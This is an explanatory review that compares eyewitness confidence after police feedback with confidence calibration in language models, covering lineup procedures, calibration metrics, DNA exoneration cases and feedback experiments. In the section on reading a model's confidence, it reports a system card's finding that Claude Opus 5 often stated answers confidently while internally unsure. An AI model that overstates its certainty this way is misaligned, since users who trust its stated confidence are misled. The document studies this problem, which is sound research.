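# Confidence after feedback in eyewitnesses and in language models

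## How confidence and accuracy are measured in witnesses and in models

Eyewitnesses who pick someone out of a police lineup can usually say how sure they are, and AI language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also give a number for their confidence in an answer. A witness's confidence becomes a much poorer guide to accuracy after someone tells the witness that the choice was right. Language models learn partly from people's judgments of their answers, which raises the questions of whether this training makes their confidence less reliable in a similar way and whether the safeguards that protect witnesses would work on models.

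### What happens at a lineup

A lineup is a memory test. The police place one suspect among several fillers, who look broadly like the suspect and whom the police know to be innocent. The lineup is now usually a set of photographs. In *Eyewitness Identification*, Yates (2017), as US Deputy Attorney General, set out procedures for federal investigators that call for at least five fillers and one suspect.

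The witness can pick the suspect (a suspect identification), pick a filler (a filler identification) or pick nobody. The police know that a filler identification is wrong, but they don't know whether a suspect identification is right, because the suspect may be innocent. Fillers are included so that a witness who guesses may pick someone known to be innocent instead of the suspect. *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (Wixted and Wells, 2017) likens a lineup made up only of suspects to a multiple-choice test with no wrong answer.

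Under the federal procedures, the officer asks the witness to say in their own words how confident they are in the identification. If the reply is vague ("I think it's #4"), the officer repeats it and asks what the witness means. The answer is recorded or written down nearly word for word. In *Confidence, Latency, and Accuracy in Eyewitness Identifications Made from Showups*, Amendola, Valdovinos Olson and colleagues (2025) surveyed US police agencies, mostly about their practice in 2019, and 84% reported collecting a confidence statement with photo lineups. About 74% let witnesses use their own words, 13% asked for a number and 13% offered a verbal scale. Only 22% of the agencies approached replied, so these shares are rough.

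The timing of a confidence statement matters as much as its form. A witness who answers months later, in court, gives retrospective confidence, which is how sure they remember having been. Feedback in the meantime can change that memory.

To find out how confidence relates to accuracy, researchers need to know who the culprit was, and in real cases they often don't. Psychologists therefore stage a crime, live or on video, and show each viewer a lineup that either contains the culprit or has another similar face in the culprit's place. They can then work out accuracy at each level of confidence, but they have two ways of doing it, and the results look very different:

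- *Accuracy over all identifications* divides correct picks of the culprit by every pick anyone made, fillers included.
- *Suspect-identification accuracy* divides correct picks of the culprit by picks of a suspect only, guilty or innocent, and leaves filler picks out.

Wixted and Wells prefer suspect-identification accuracy for courts because fillers are not prosecuted. They illustrate its floor with witnesses who only guess. If 1,000 people choose at random from six-person lineups that contain the culprit, and another 1,000 do the same with lineups that don't, about 167 in the first group pick the guilty suspect and about 167 in the second pick the innocent one. Suspect-identification accuracy is therefore 50%, even though nobody remembered anything. If filler picks are counted as errors, the same guessers are right about 8% of the time.

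That 50% floor also depends on the culprit being in half of the lineups, as is typical in experiments. Wixted and Wells point out that the share may be smaller in police work, which would lower accuracy.

Accuracy over all identifications is the fairer figure to compare with a model's accuracy, because a model's wrong answers include no harmless subset to set aside. A percentage from a witness study focused on what matters in court therefore shouldn't be compared directly with one from a chatbot test.

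### How an assistant model is made

Developers build an assistant in stages, and the stages give the model quite different kinds of feedback.

Training begins with random parameters and a very large body of text, from which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). This produces a base model, which *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages, describes as a model that "knows a great deal and can do almost nothing with it on command". The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls everything after this stage post-training.

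Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. Developers show the model example instructions with good answers, and the model learns to imitate the answers. After this training, it replies to a question instead of, say, continuing it with more questions.

Preference training comes next. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard method, in which the fine-tuned model writes several answers to the same prompt and people rank them. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer people will prefer. Developers then adjust the assistant so that its answers score well with the reward model, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but trains the assistant directly on pairs of ranked answers, without a separate reward model. Often another language model judges the answers instead of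 a person. Neither procedure requires the preferred answer to be correct, and a rater who can't check a claim will still choose an answer.

Training on checkable answers replaces the rater with a program. The model tries to solve a mathematics problem or write a piece of code, and it earns a reward only if the result passes the program's test. According to *What Broke & Why*, developers working on such tasks often skip preference training.

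Two models that both count as "post-trained" may have been trained very differently, and a finding about one need not apply to the other. The differences are easy to see in the Olmo 3 family, because the Allen Institute for AI published the model as it stood after each stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Think" version that went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning, and an "RL-Zero" version that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Even these labels are slightly imprecise, because the last stage of the Think version also drew on general chat, where no program can check whether an answer is right.

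Commercial developers tell outsiders much less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 mentions post-training and paid workers who do "preference selection", but it doesn't give a stage-by-stage account that would let anyone measure confidence before and after.

### Reading a model's confidence

A witness has one confidence to report. With a model there are at least three things a researcher might measure, and they can disagree.

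The most direct is token probability. At every step a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer *y* to a question *x* is the product of these:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the answer, and each factor is the probability of one token given the question and the tokens before it. On a multiple-choice question, the researcher reads off the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D". Free-text answers are harder to score. Every extra token shrinks the product, so researchers often take its *T*-th root to compare answers of different lengths. A model may also spread its probability over several wordings of the same fact, so each wording can have a low probability even when their total is high.

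Another method asks the model to judge its own answer. The researcher shows it the question with a proposed answer, asks whether that answer is correct, and records the probability, called P(True), that the model assigns to the word "true". This probability still comes from inside the model, but it concerns whether the answer is correct rather than how it is worded.

Stated confidence is what a model writes, such as a percentage or a phrase, when someone asks how sure it is. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, offered models seven phrases from "very low" to "very high" and assigned them evenly spaced values between 0 and 1. Stated confidence is the closest measure to a witness's statement, and the only one most users see. Users also infer confidence from hedges and refusals, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense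 (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, though these are harder to score.

A model's stated confidence can differ from its internal uncertainty. Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. The comparable gap is very hard to observe in human witnesses. Models are easier to study in this respect because researchers can read their token probabilities.

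### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy, so that 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are right. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of a single answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe a model that reports 70% confidence on every answer and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones.

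Confidence has good discrimination when right answers tend to get higher ratings than wrong ones, regardless of how high or low the ratings are overall.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts *N* answers into *M* bins by confidence, often ten bins each ten percentage points wide, and computes

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

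where |*B*<sub>m</sub>| is the number of answers in bin *m*, acc is the share of them that are right and conf is their average confidence. In words: take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, ignore its sign, and average the gaps with the fuller bins counting for more. Zero is perfect. The choice of bins can change the result, because a bin wide enough to hold some overconfident answers and some underconfident ones lets the two cancel.

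ECE also depends on how the model's confidence is measured. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense tested the base version of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, on multiple-choice questions from 57 disciplines. Its ECE was 0.10 when confidence was measured by token probability, 0.04 by P(True), 0.34 by verbal scale and 0.52 by stated percentage. These figures cover only one model and one set of questions. Part of the spread arises because the study scored the model's confidence in all four options, not just the one it favoured. Only one option in four is right, so a model that answers "80%" for every option has an ECE of 0.55. An ECE calculated this way isn't comparable with one based only on the answers a model chose.

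The common measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 means that confidence ranks them no better than chance. The AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so adding the same amount to all of a model's confidences doesn't change it.

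Three imaginary systems show how far the two measures can come apart. Each answers the same 100 questions and gets 75 right.

| | Confidence | Right answers | ECE | AUROC | Wrong answers at 95% or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90% on 50 answers, 60% on the other 50 | 45 and 30 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| System B | 95% on all 100 | 75 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 25 |
| System C | 99% on 50 answers, 85% on the other 50 | 45 and 30 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 5 |

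System A is right on 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence and on 60% of those it gives with 60% confidence, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is zero in both groups. System B has a single gap of 20 points, between 95% confidence and 75% accuracy. System C sorts its answers into the same two groups as A but overstates its accuracy by 9 points in the first and 25 in the second, an average of 17 points.

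The AUROC of 0.70 is calculated by comparing every right answer with every wrong answer and counting ties as half. In A, a random right answer is in the upper group with probability 45/75, and a random wrong answer is in the lower group with probability 20/25, so the right answer has the higher confidence in 48% of pairs. Another 44% of pairs are ties, and adding half of them brings the total to 70%. C has the same AUROC because its groups are the same and in the same order. In B every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.50.

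The last column counts high-confidence errors, wrong answers given with near certainty, which are the ones most likely to hurt somebody.

System A also shows that confidence and accuracy can be strongly related even when the correlation between them is low. Its calibration is perfect, but its correlation is only 0.35. Psychologists relied on this correlation for decades and found it low in witnesses, so courts mistakenly concluded that confidence meant little. Wixted and Wells describe a 2006 experiment by Brewer and Wells in which the correlations were 0.32 and 0.36, but witnesses at the bottom of the confidence scale were right 27% of the time and those at the top 85%. A claim that confidence is "unreliable" is therefore hard to judge without knowing which statistic it is based on.

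Published calibration figures for the leading models are scarce. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them. OpenAI's report on the older GPT-4 included them. Most of the detailed evidence therefore comes from open models, which are usually smaller.

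Feedback that corrupts a witness's confidence, or training that corrupts a model's, could do the kind of damage seen in B or the kind seen in C, and the difference matters for all the evidence on both. With C, anyone who has a record of past answers can learn to read 99% as 90% and 85% as 60%, which makes C as good as A. The same record for B supports only one correction, from 95% to 75%. This brings B's ECE to zero but doesn't help identify which 25 answers are wrong. B's confidence no longer contains that information, so it would have to come from somewhere else, such as a statement written down before the damage.

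## How far a witness's first statement of confidence can be trusted

A record of a witness's first statement of confidence is worth protecting only if the statement helps show whether the identification was accurate. For decades most psychologists doubted that it did, and American courts adopted their view. The evidence now suggests that it does, at least for adults who pick someone from a fair lineup, but researchers still disagree about how much weight to give a single confident witness.

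### Why researchers distrusted confidence

Doubts that a witness's confidence indicates accuracy go back to experiments in the late 1970s. Researchers correlated witnesses' confidence with their accuracy, scored 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, and the correlations were mostly between 0 and 0.20. In 1995 Sporer and three colleagues pooled 30 experiments and found a higher correlation, 0.41, among witnesses who had picked somebody. But Wixted and Wells complain that other psychologists kept citing their paper as proof of a weak relation.

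DNA tests have cleared people whom confident witnesses helped to convict. *Using objective measures to examine the effect of suspect-filler similarity* (McKinley and Peterson, 2023) reports 397 DNA exonerations in the United States, 261 of them with at least one mistaken eyewitness. In response to such cases, Georgia's Supreme Court advised trial judges in 2005 to stop telling jurors that they could consider a witness's certainty, and New Jersey's 2012 jury instructions describe confidence as "generally an unreliable indicator of accuracy".

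The correlation was a poor basis for this, because it can be low even when calibration is perfect, as it was for System A. Juslin, Olsson and Winman pointed out in 1996 that it depends on how widely the witnesses' confidence happens to vary. For a perfectly calibrated group it works out as

$$r = \frac{\sigma_c}{\sqrt{\bar a\,(1-\bar a)}}$$

where σ<sub>c</sub> is the standard deviation of confidence and *ā* is the overall share of right identifications. Suppose half the witnesses say 40%, the other half say 80%, and both halves are exactly as accurate as they say. The standard deviation is 0.20, overall accuracy is 60%, and *r* is 0.41. That is the pooled figure that so many people read as weak. A correlation of 1 would require every witness to be either certain of being right or certain of being wrong, and people who are certain of being wrong don't pick anyone.

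### What the reanalysis found

Wixted and Wells calculated suspect-identification accuracy at each level of confidence in three of the 30 experiments that Sporer and colleagues had pooled, the only ones for which they could still get the raw data. The average correlation between confidence and accuracy in the three was 0.37, yet accuracy rose from 61% at the lowest level of confidence to 97% at the highest.

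They then collected 20 later studies of adults in which the experimenters meant the lineups to be fair and witnesses rated their confidence within five minutes of choosing. Fifteen of these used a scale from 0 to 100. Witnesses who rated their confidence from 0 to 20 were right about the suspect 63.7% of the time on average, with a range across studies of 37.5% to 83.3%. Those who rated it from 90 to 100 were right 97.1% of the time on average, with a range of 94.2% to 99.7%.

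Part of the height of these numbers comes from leaving out filler picks. Most of the experiments had no designated innocent suspect, so Wixted and Wells had to estimate how often witnesses would have picked one. In a fair lineup of *n* people without the culprit, one wrong pick in *n* should land on the innocent suspect. If *a* is the accuracy when every pick from such a lineup counts as an error, suspect-identification accuracy is

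$$s = \frac{a}{a + (1-a)/n}$$

With six-person lineups, an *a* of 80% turns into 96%, and an *a* of 40% turns into 80%. The correction is reasonable if the lineup really is fair, but a lot hangs on it. In the experiment behind *Reflector variables in augmented reality lineups*, adults picked the culprit 100 times and made 77 wrong picks from eight-person lineups without the culprit. Their accuracy is 56.5% if all 77 count as picks of an innocent suspect and 91.2% if only one in eight does. It is 85.8% if the divisor is 4.64, an estimate of how many lineup members were realistic choices. (All three figures lump together every level of confidence.)

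Wixted and Wells also plotted the 15 studies with filler picks counted as errors, and calibration was almost perfect on average. Individual studies have usually found the most confident witnesses somewhat overconfident by this measure. The average is the result to compare with a language model's calibration. It means that people tested fairly, before anyone has commented on their choice, are well calibrated on average.

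Wixted and Wells explain the link between confidence and accuracy with signal detection theory, a standard account of how people decide whether they recognise something. Each face gives the witness some feeling of a match with memory. That feeling is usually strong only for the culprit, and witnesses need a stronger feeling to say "certain" than to say "maybe". In their example, 37% of tests with the culprit's face produce a high-confidence identification, compared with 2% of tests with an innocent face. The figures for low-confidence identifications are much closer, at 13% and 9%. High-confidence identifications are therefore right about 95% of the time, and low-confidence ones about 59%.

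The same account predicts when confidence should be a poor guide to accuracy. If a witness sees an innocent suspect's face repeatedly, the face feels more familiar each time, and that familiarity can pass the threshold for certainty. A comment from a police officer gives the witness a reason for confidence that has nothing to do with memory.

### The five rules and the case of Ronald Cotton

In 1985 Jennifer Thompson testified that Ronald Cotton had raped her. She was confident, and the jury convicted him largely on her word. He spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence showed that the attacker was Bobby Poole.

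When police first showed Thompson photographs, she hesitated for nearly five minutes and then said "I think this is the guy". She became more confident after the police gave her confirming feedback. Writing about the case in the *New York Times* in 2000, she remembered being "completely confident" when she picked out the photograph. Wixted and Wells mainly blame the legal system for ignoring her hesitant first answer.

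They describe conditions as pristine when the police follow five rules, which come from a 1998 paper for the American Psychology-Law Society.

*One suspect per lineup.* All the photographs Thompson saw were of suspects, so any choice would have given the police somebody to charge. Cotton was the only suspect in a later live lineup, but Thompson had already picked his photograph. Poole was not in the photographs or the live lineup.

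The suspect shouldn't stand out in the lineup. If the witness described a man with a moustache and only one person in the lineup has one, someone who never saw the crime could pick out the suspect. Researchers check for this by giving the description to people who weren't there and asking them to pick the suspect. In a fair six-person lineup, they should succeed about one time in six. Even confident identifications are much less accurate when the suspect stands out. Wetmore and colleagues compared fair and biased lineups in 2015, and witnesses at the top of a seven-point confidence scale were right about the suspect 100% of the time with the fair ones and 80% with the biased ones. In a 2016 experiment by Colloff, Wade and Strange, the drop was from about 86% to about 66%.

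Choosing fillers who fit the verbal description doesn't always make a lineup fair. Michael McAlister became a suspect because he resembled a composite sketch made with the victim's help. He looked strikingly like the real attacker, the victim identified him, and he spent 29 years in prison. Wixted and Wells advise that when a suspect is found through a sketch, the fillers should resemble the sketch too.

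Witnesses often feel that they have failed if they choose nobody from a lineup. A warning that the culprit may be absent tells them that "none of these" can be the right answer. An officer can easily undo the warning, for instance by saying on the telephone that the police have caught the man. Quinlivan and colleagues found in 2012 that such suggestions largely cancelled the warning's effect, leading to more mistaken identifications and making witnesses more confident in them.

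A blind administrator, who doesn't know which person is the suspect, can't steer the witness towards that person or show relief afterwards. Blind administration also makes the record more accurate. In a 2014 experiment by Rodriguez and Berry, volunteers who ran lineups blind recorded every choice, while volunteers who knew the suspect commonly left out filler picks. These omissions matter because a filler pick is mild evidence that the suspect is innocent.

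The administrator asks for a confidence statement immediately, before anyone can comment, because confirming feedback can change both a witness's confidence and their memory of how confident they were. Whether the statement is in words or numbers seems to matter less. According to Palo Alto University's *Making Determinations About the Accuracy of Eyewitnesses' Identifications of Criminal Suspects*, which summarises a 2021 journal article, both are informative. Dutch guidelines advise the police not to ask about confidence at all, but the experiments in *The confidence-accuracy relationship for lineup decisions holds for the Dutch identification procedure* do not support that advice.

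### Real witnesses in Minnesota and Houston

Nobody knows for certain which suspects are guilty in real cases, so field researchers have to work from how often witnesses pick fillers. In a fair, blind lineup with one suspect and five fillers, witnesses with no real memory of the culprit should pick a filler five times as often as the suspect. If witnesses pick suspects far more often than that, memory must account for some of those picks.

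Klobuchar, Steblay and Caligiuri (2006) ran a pilot study with 206 witnesses in Hennepin County, Minnesota. In lineups where the suspect was a stranger, witnesses made 26 fast, completely certain identifications and picked the suspect in 25 of them. If they had been guessing, they would have picked the suspect about four times. When they were less certain, they picked the suspect in about 60% of their identifications. The numbers are small, and nobody tested the lineups for fairness.

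In the larger study, *Estimating the reliability of eyewitness identifications from police lineups*, Wixted, Mickes and colleagues (2016) analysed 348 blind six-person photo lineups from the robbery division of the Houston police in 2013. None of the witnesses had known the suspect before the crime. They picked the suspect 114 times, a filler 104 times and nobody 130 times. Of the high-confidence identifications, 72 were of suspects and 17 of fillers.

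Their simplest estimate assumes that half the lineups contained the culprit and that witnesses either recognise the culprit or guess. Witnesses who guess pick a filler five times as often as the suspect, so 104 filler picks imply about 21 guesses that picked the suspect. The other 93 or so of the 114 suspect identifications would have come from recognition. About 14 of the 21 guesses would have picked an innocent suspect and 7 a guilty one, which makes 100 of the 114 identifications correct, or 88%. The same calculation gives 97% for high confidence, 87% for medium and 64% for low.

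These estimates come from a model that could be wrong, so Wixted and colleagues tried a more detailed one, based on signal detection theory, on data from an experiment with 908 people in parks and shopping centres. The experimenters knew which lineups contained the right person, but the model recovered the accuracy at each level of confidence without that information. The Houston files also provide some independent support. Officers reported other evidence against the suspect in 97 of the 114 cases where the witness had picked the suspect, but in only 67 of the 130 where the witness picked nobody.

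It is less certain that the lineups were fair. The researchers tested a random sample of 30, and people given only the description picked the suspect 18% of the time, close to the 17% expected by chance. However, lineups from another part of the Houston study, in which the officer knew the suspect but couldn't see which photograph the witness was viewing, failed the same test. After critics raised this problem, Wixted and Mickes (2025) reanalyzed the data in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*. They found evidence against the idea that unfair lineups had distorted the estimates, and a laboratory study that copied the main features of the Houston procedure led to similar conclusions.

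### How the share of guilty suspects changes the figures

The detailed model also estimated that 35% of the Houston lineups contained the culprit, which means about two-thirds of the suspects were innocent. That estimate covers only one police department, but low shares elsewhere wouldn't be surprising. In a national survey that Wixted and Wells cite, more than a third of US investigators said they needed no evidence before putting someone in a lineup. Behrman and Richards looked at 306 lineups in northern California in which the witness had identified someone. In 40% of them, the police had no earlier evidence against the suspect.

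The effect on accuracy follows from Bayes' rule. Let *b* be the share of lineups that contain the culprit, and let *R* be how many times as often witnesses at a given level of confidence pick a guilty suspect as an innocent one, when they see equal numbers of each. Then

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = R \times \frac{b}{1-b}$$

The averages from the 15 laboratory studies imply an *R* of about 33 at the top of the confidence scale and 1.8 at the bottom. If witnesses behave the same way whatever the share, accuracy changes as follows.

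| Lineups that contain the culprit | Accuracy at 90–100 confidence | Accuracy at 0–20 confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 64% |
| 35% | 95% | 49% |
| 25% | 92% | 37% |
| 10% | 79% | 16% |

Wixted and Wells did a similar calculation using one experiment's fair lineups and fewer confidence levels. High-confidence identifications stayed more than 90% accurate until the share of lineups containing the culprit fell below 35%, at which point low-confidence identifications were 63% accurate. High-confidence identifications therefore remain accurate over a wide range, but they can't be relied on if a police department puts people in lineups on a hunch. Police can raise the share of lineups that contain the culprit by requiring some evidence against a suspect first.

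A second kind of selection happens between the lineup and the courtroom. Wixted and Wells imagine 10,000 suspects whom witnesses have identified with high confidence, 98% of them guilty. Suppose all 200 innocent suspects insist on a trial but only 3% of the guilty do, because the rest plead guilty. Then 200 innocent and 294 guilty people go on trial, so about 40% of the defendants are innocent. Under other assumptions they try, the identifications that reach trial are still 96% accurate. Nobody knows the true number, so an expert who quotes the 98% to a jury could mislead it badly.

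### Disputes over high confidence

Police rarely follow all five rules perfectly. In a commentary on Wixted and Wells, Elizabeth Loftus and Rachel Greenspan observed that departments follow some of the rules more consistently than others, and asked how to interpret a lineup that meets only some of them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find* also quotes them calling the new analysis's findings important.

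Mickes, Clark and Gronlund (2017) replied in the same issue of the journal, in *Distilling the Confidence-Accuracy Message*, that "confidence is informative if the conditions are pristine" doesn't mean "only if". They noted that even in unfair lineups, confident witnesses were right more often than hesitant ones. In one of their experiments, suspect identifications were 93% accurate whether or not witnesses were warned that the culprit might be absent. Clark and colleagues had found that when an administrator steered witnesses towards an innocent suspect, the witnesses went along but with lower confidence. Mickes and colleagues worried that jurors who learned to look for broken rules would ignore the witness's confidence, which is more informative.

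They are right that the five rules don't have equal evidence behind them. The case for fair lineups and immediate statements is strong, but Wixted and Wells say that nobody has studied in detail how breaking the other rules affects the accuracy of high-confidence identifications. The reply, however, is mainly about discrimination, or how well confidence ranks witnesses by accuracy. Confidence still ranks them fairly well after an unfair lineup, but witnesses who say they are "certain" are right less often, between about 66% and 88% of the time in the experiments that Wixted and Wells review. A juror who knew how unfair the lineup was could allow for this.

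Jurors often can't know how far to trust a witness's first statement of confidence. Sauer, Palmer and Brewer (2019), in *Pitfalls in using eyewitness confidence*, accept the strong claims as a description of many identifications taken together. They object to applying the average to a single case, because it will often be impossible to establish whether that particular lineup was fair. They still regard confidence as a useful guide when the police have collected it properly. The difficulty of judging a particular lineup seems the most serious limit on the 97% figure, and better experiments won't remove it, because the missing information is about the individual case.

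Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020), in *Convicting with confidence?*, dispute a different part of the argument. Wixted and Wells had cited Brandon Garrett's study of trial records to support their claim that witnesses first identified most DNA exonerees with low confidence. Garrett and his colleagues say the records can't support that claim. Of 161 trials with a mistaken eyewitness, 34 included testimony that the witness had been unsure at first. In 64, the witness had at some point picked a filler, another suspect or nobody, and in 15 the witness claimed never to have seen the attacker's face. These groups overlap and together make up 91 of the 161 trials, or 57%. For the other 70, the records give no sign either way. The whole identification procedure was on record in only four of the 161 cases, and everything else depends on what witnesses said at trial, which is retrospective confidence.

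The critics are plainly right on this point. The exonerations include striking cases like Thompson's, but they can't show how rare it is for a witness to be confident and wrong at first. The missing records aren't evidence that such errors are common either, and Berkowitz and colleagues acknowledge that more of the witnesses may have been unsure than the transcripts show.

A witness's "first" identification may not be the first. A victim may see a suspect's photograph in a newspaper or on Facebook, become convinced, and then pick the same face from a fair lineup with complete confidence. None of the five rules prevents this. In 321 of 703 exonerations with a mistaken eyewitness, the person first became a suspect through some earlier use of a witness's memory, such as a description or a chance sighting in the street.

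How far confidence can be trusted also depends on the witness. Berkowitz and colleagues cite work by Grabman, Dodson and others in which people who were poor at recognising faces were right only about 60% of the time when they were 100% confident. Children under 11 tend to be overconfident in their mistakes, and confidence is also less informative for witnesses aged 40 or over. Averages from adult experiments don't show these differences, and police don't normally measure how well a witness recognises faces.

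The evidence on poor viewing conditions is divided. In several of the experiments that Wixted and Wells review, a week's delay, a five-second view or a distraction made witnesses less accurate overall, but the few who were still highly confident were about as accurate as highly confident witnesses in better conditions. Wixted and Mickes report the same pattern for long viewing distances, but leave open what happens in extreme conditions. However, *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration* describes a 2025 experiment that varied how long children and adults saw the person, in which high confidence didn't predict accuracy. This one result doesn't overturn the other findings, but it is hard to dismiss because the experiment used more realistic scenes than ordinary video.

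Some researchers now want police to record how quickly a witness decides as well. *Comparing the strength of the confidence-accuracy versus response time-accuracy relationship* reports experiments in which correct identifications were faster than false ones, and confidence and speed together predicted accuracy best. Speed may be especially useful in a showup, where officers present a single person to the witness soon after the crime. A showup has no fillers, so any identification made by guessing falls on the suspect. When photographs are used, confidence is also often less informative in a showup than in a lineup. Mickes, Amendola and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups*, tested live showups with 229 people in a laboratory and found that identifications were more likely to be correct when they were both confident and fast.

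## What confirming feedback does to a witness's certainty

In 1998, Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield found that one approving sentence after a lineup makes witnesses remember having been surer of their choice than they were. Psychologists call this the post-identification feedback effect. This finding and the experiments that followed it are the main evidence for recording a witness's confidence before anyone comments on the choice.

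### The 1998 experiment

Wells and Bradfield showed people security-camera footage and then a lineup that did not include the man they had seen. Every witness picked somebody, so every witness was wrong. Some, chosen at random, then heard "Good, you identified the suspect". Others heard that the suspect was a different person in the lineup, and the rest heard nothing about their choice. All of them then answered the kind of questions witnesses face at trial, including how certain they had been when they made the identification.

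The wording of that last question matters. A witness who learns that the police suspect the same man has some reason to feel surer now, because the police may have other evidence, but the remark can't change how sure the witness felt a minute earlier. If the groups remember different levels of certainty, the remark has distorted the memory of the witnesses who heard it.

Greenspan (2018), in *A New Method of Studying Confidence Malleability*, reports effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. By convention, 0.8 is a large effect. Confirming feedback raised remembered certainty by 1.56 standard deviations, and it raised ten of the eleven answers in all. Telling witnesses they had picked the wrong person changed only four of the eleven answers, with a *d* of 0.27.

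*Distorted Retrospective Eyewitness Reports as Functions of Feedback and Delay* (Wells, Olson and Charman, 2003) reports the answers from a later version with 253 students. The students watched a one-minute video of a man on a roof dropping an object down an air shaft, and learned only afterwards that it was a bomb. They then saw a six-person lineup that did not include the bomber. If a student hesitated, the experimenter encouraged them to choose someone as best they could. The control group heard only the number of the photograph they had chosen, while the confirming group also heard "Good, you identified the actual suspect". Some students answered the questions the same day and others two days later.

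| Average answer | No feedback, same day | Confirming feedback, same day | No feedback, two days later | Confirming feedback, two days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty at the time of choosing | 37% | 64% | 44% | 76% |
| How good the view was (0–10) | 6.2 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 7.8 |
| Attention paid to the face (0–10) | 5.4 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 6.7 |
| How easy the choice was (0–10) | 3.5 | 5.5 | 3.6 | 6.5 |
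| Willingness to testify (0–10) | 3.0 | 4.9 | 2.9 | 6.3 |

Another group heard the confirming remark only when they returned two days later, and they remembered being 71% certain. Across all the timings, feedback raised remembered certainty from about 40% to about 70%. The standard deviation was about 25 points, which gives a *d* of 1.19. None of these students had picked the right man, so even 40% was too high.

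Neither kind of delay made a significant difference, although the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. An officer who waits until the drive home to congratulate the witness may therefore do about as much harm as one who does so immediately.

### How large the effect is across studies

*Memory distortion in eyewitnesses* (Douglass and Steblay, 2006) combined 20 tests with more than 2,400 witnesses. Confirming feedback had large effects on witnesses' memory of how certain they had been, how good their view was and how much attention they paid. It had smaller effects on answers to more factual questions, such as how long the culprit was in sight. Negative feedback had smaller effects still.

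Steblay, Wells and Douglass published a second meta-analysis in 2014, with about 7,000 participants from 20 articles. *Meta-Analyses of Estimator and System Variables*, a set of slides that previewed it for the US National Academies, gives a *d* of 0.98 for both certainty and willingness to testify, 0.86 for how easy the choice was, 0.58 for view and 0.48 for attention. The effect on certainty is still large, though well below the 1.56 of the first experiment, as often happens when other laboratories repeat a striking result.

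Smalarz (2015), in *Pre-Feedback Eyewitness Statements*, cites figures from the same meta-analysis showing that 6% of mistaken witnesses said they had been at least 80% confident without feedback, compared with 29% after confirming feedback. This is close to what a bell curve predicts. If 6% of a group lies above some threshold, moving the whole group up by 0.98 standard deviations puts about 28% above it. A moderate change in average confidence can therefore produce nearly five times as many witnesses who are both confident and wrong, the ones who do the most damage in court.

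Most of these experiments leave the culprit out of the lineup and don't warn witnesses that he may be absent. This is an easy way to get many mistaken witnesses, but it is bad police practice, and the effect of feedback might have depended on it. Semmler, Brewer and Wells tested this in 2004 by giving the warning and using lineups with and without the culprit. Feedback still inflated confidence, both in witnesses who picked someone and in those who said the culprit wasn't there. Other researchers have found the effect in children, older people, people identifying a voice and witnesses to real crimes.

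### Why mistaken witnesses gain more

Bradfield, Wells and Olson found in 2002 that confirming feedback raised the remembered certainty of mistaken witnesses more than that of accurate ones. The correlation between certainty and accuracy fell from 0.58 to 0.37. If the accurate and mistaken groups were equal in size and certainty was roughly bell-shaped in each, that corresponds to a fall in AUROC from about 0.84 to 0.71. The 2014 meta-analysis also found a larger effect on mistaken witnesses. A court therefore can't correct for feedback by subtracting the same amount from the certainty of every witness who heard it.

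Part of this may be because a witness who is already 80% certain can gain only 20 points. Bell, Menne and Buchner (2026) examined the question better in *Validating a multinomial processing tree model for measuring confidence in lineups*, with 1,565 people. Each participant watched four men attack a football fan and then saw four lineups, two containing one attacker each and two containing none. After each response, a randomly chosen message on the screen either praised the answer and said that most people agreed, or said that most people had answered differently. The confidence scale appeared just below the message, and ratings of 71% or more counted as high confidence.

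The published counts allow a comparison of right and wrong picks, with fillers counted as wrong:

| | After negative feedback | After positive feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right picks made with high confidence | 242 of 618 (39%) | 375 of 623 (60%) |
| Wrong picks made with high confidence | 152 of 1,298 (12%) | 497 of 1,337 (37%) |
| Share of high-confidence picks that were right | 61% | 43% |
| AUROC, from three levels of confidence | 0.65 | 0.62 |

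About 32% of people's picks were right, whether they received praise or negative feedback. Compared with negative feedback, praise made high confidence about one and a half times as common among right picks and more than three times as common among wrong ones. As a result, most high-confidence picks were right after negative feedback, but most were wrong after praise.

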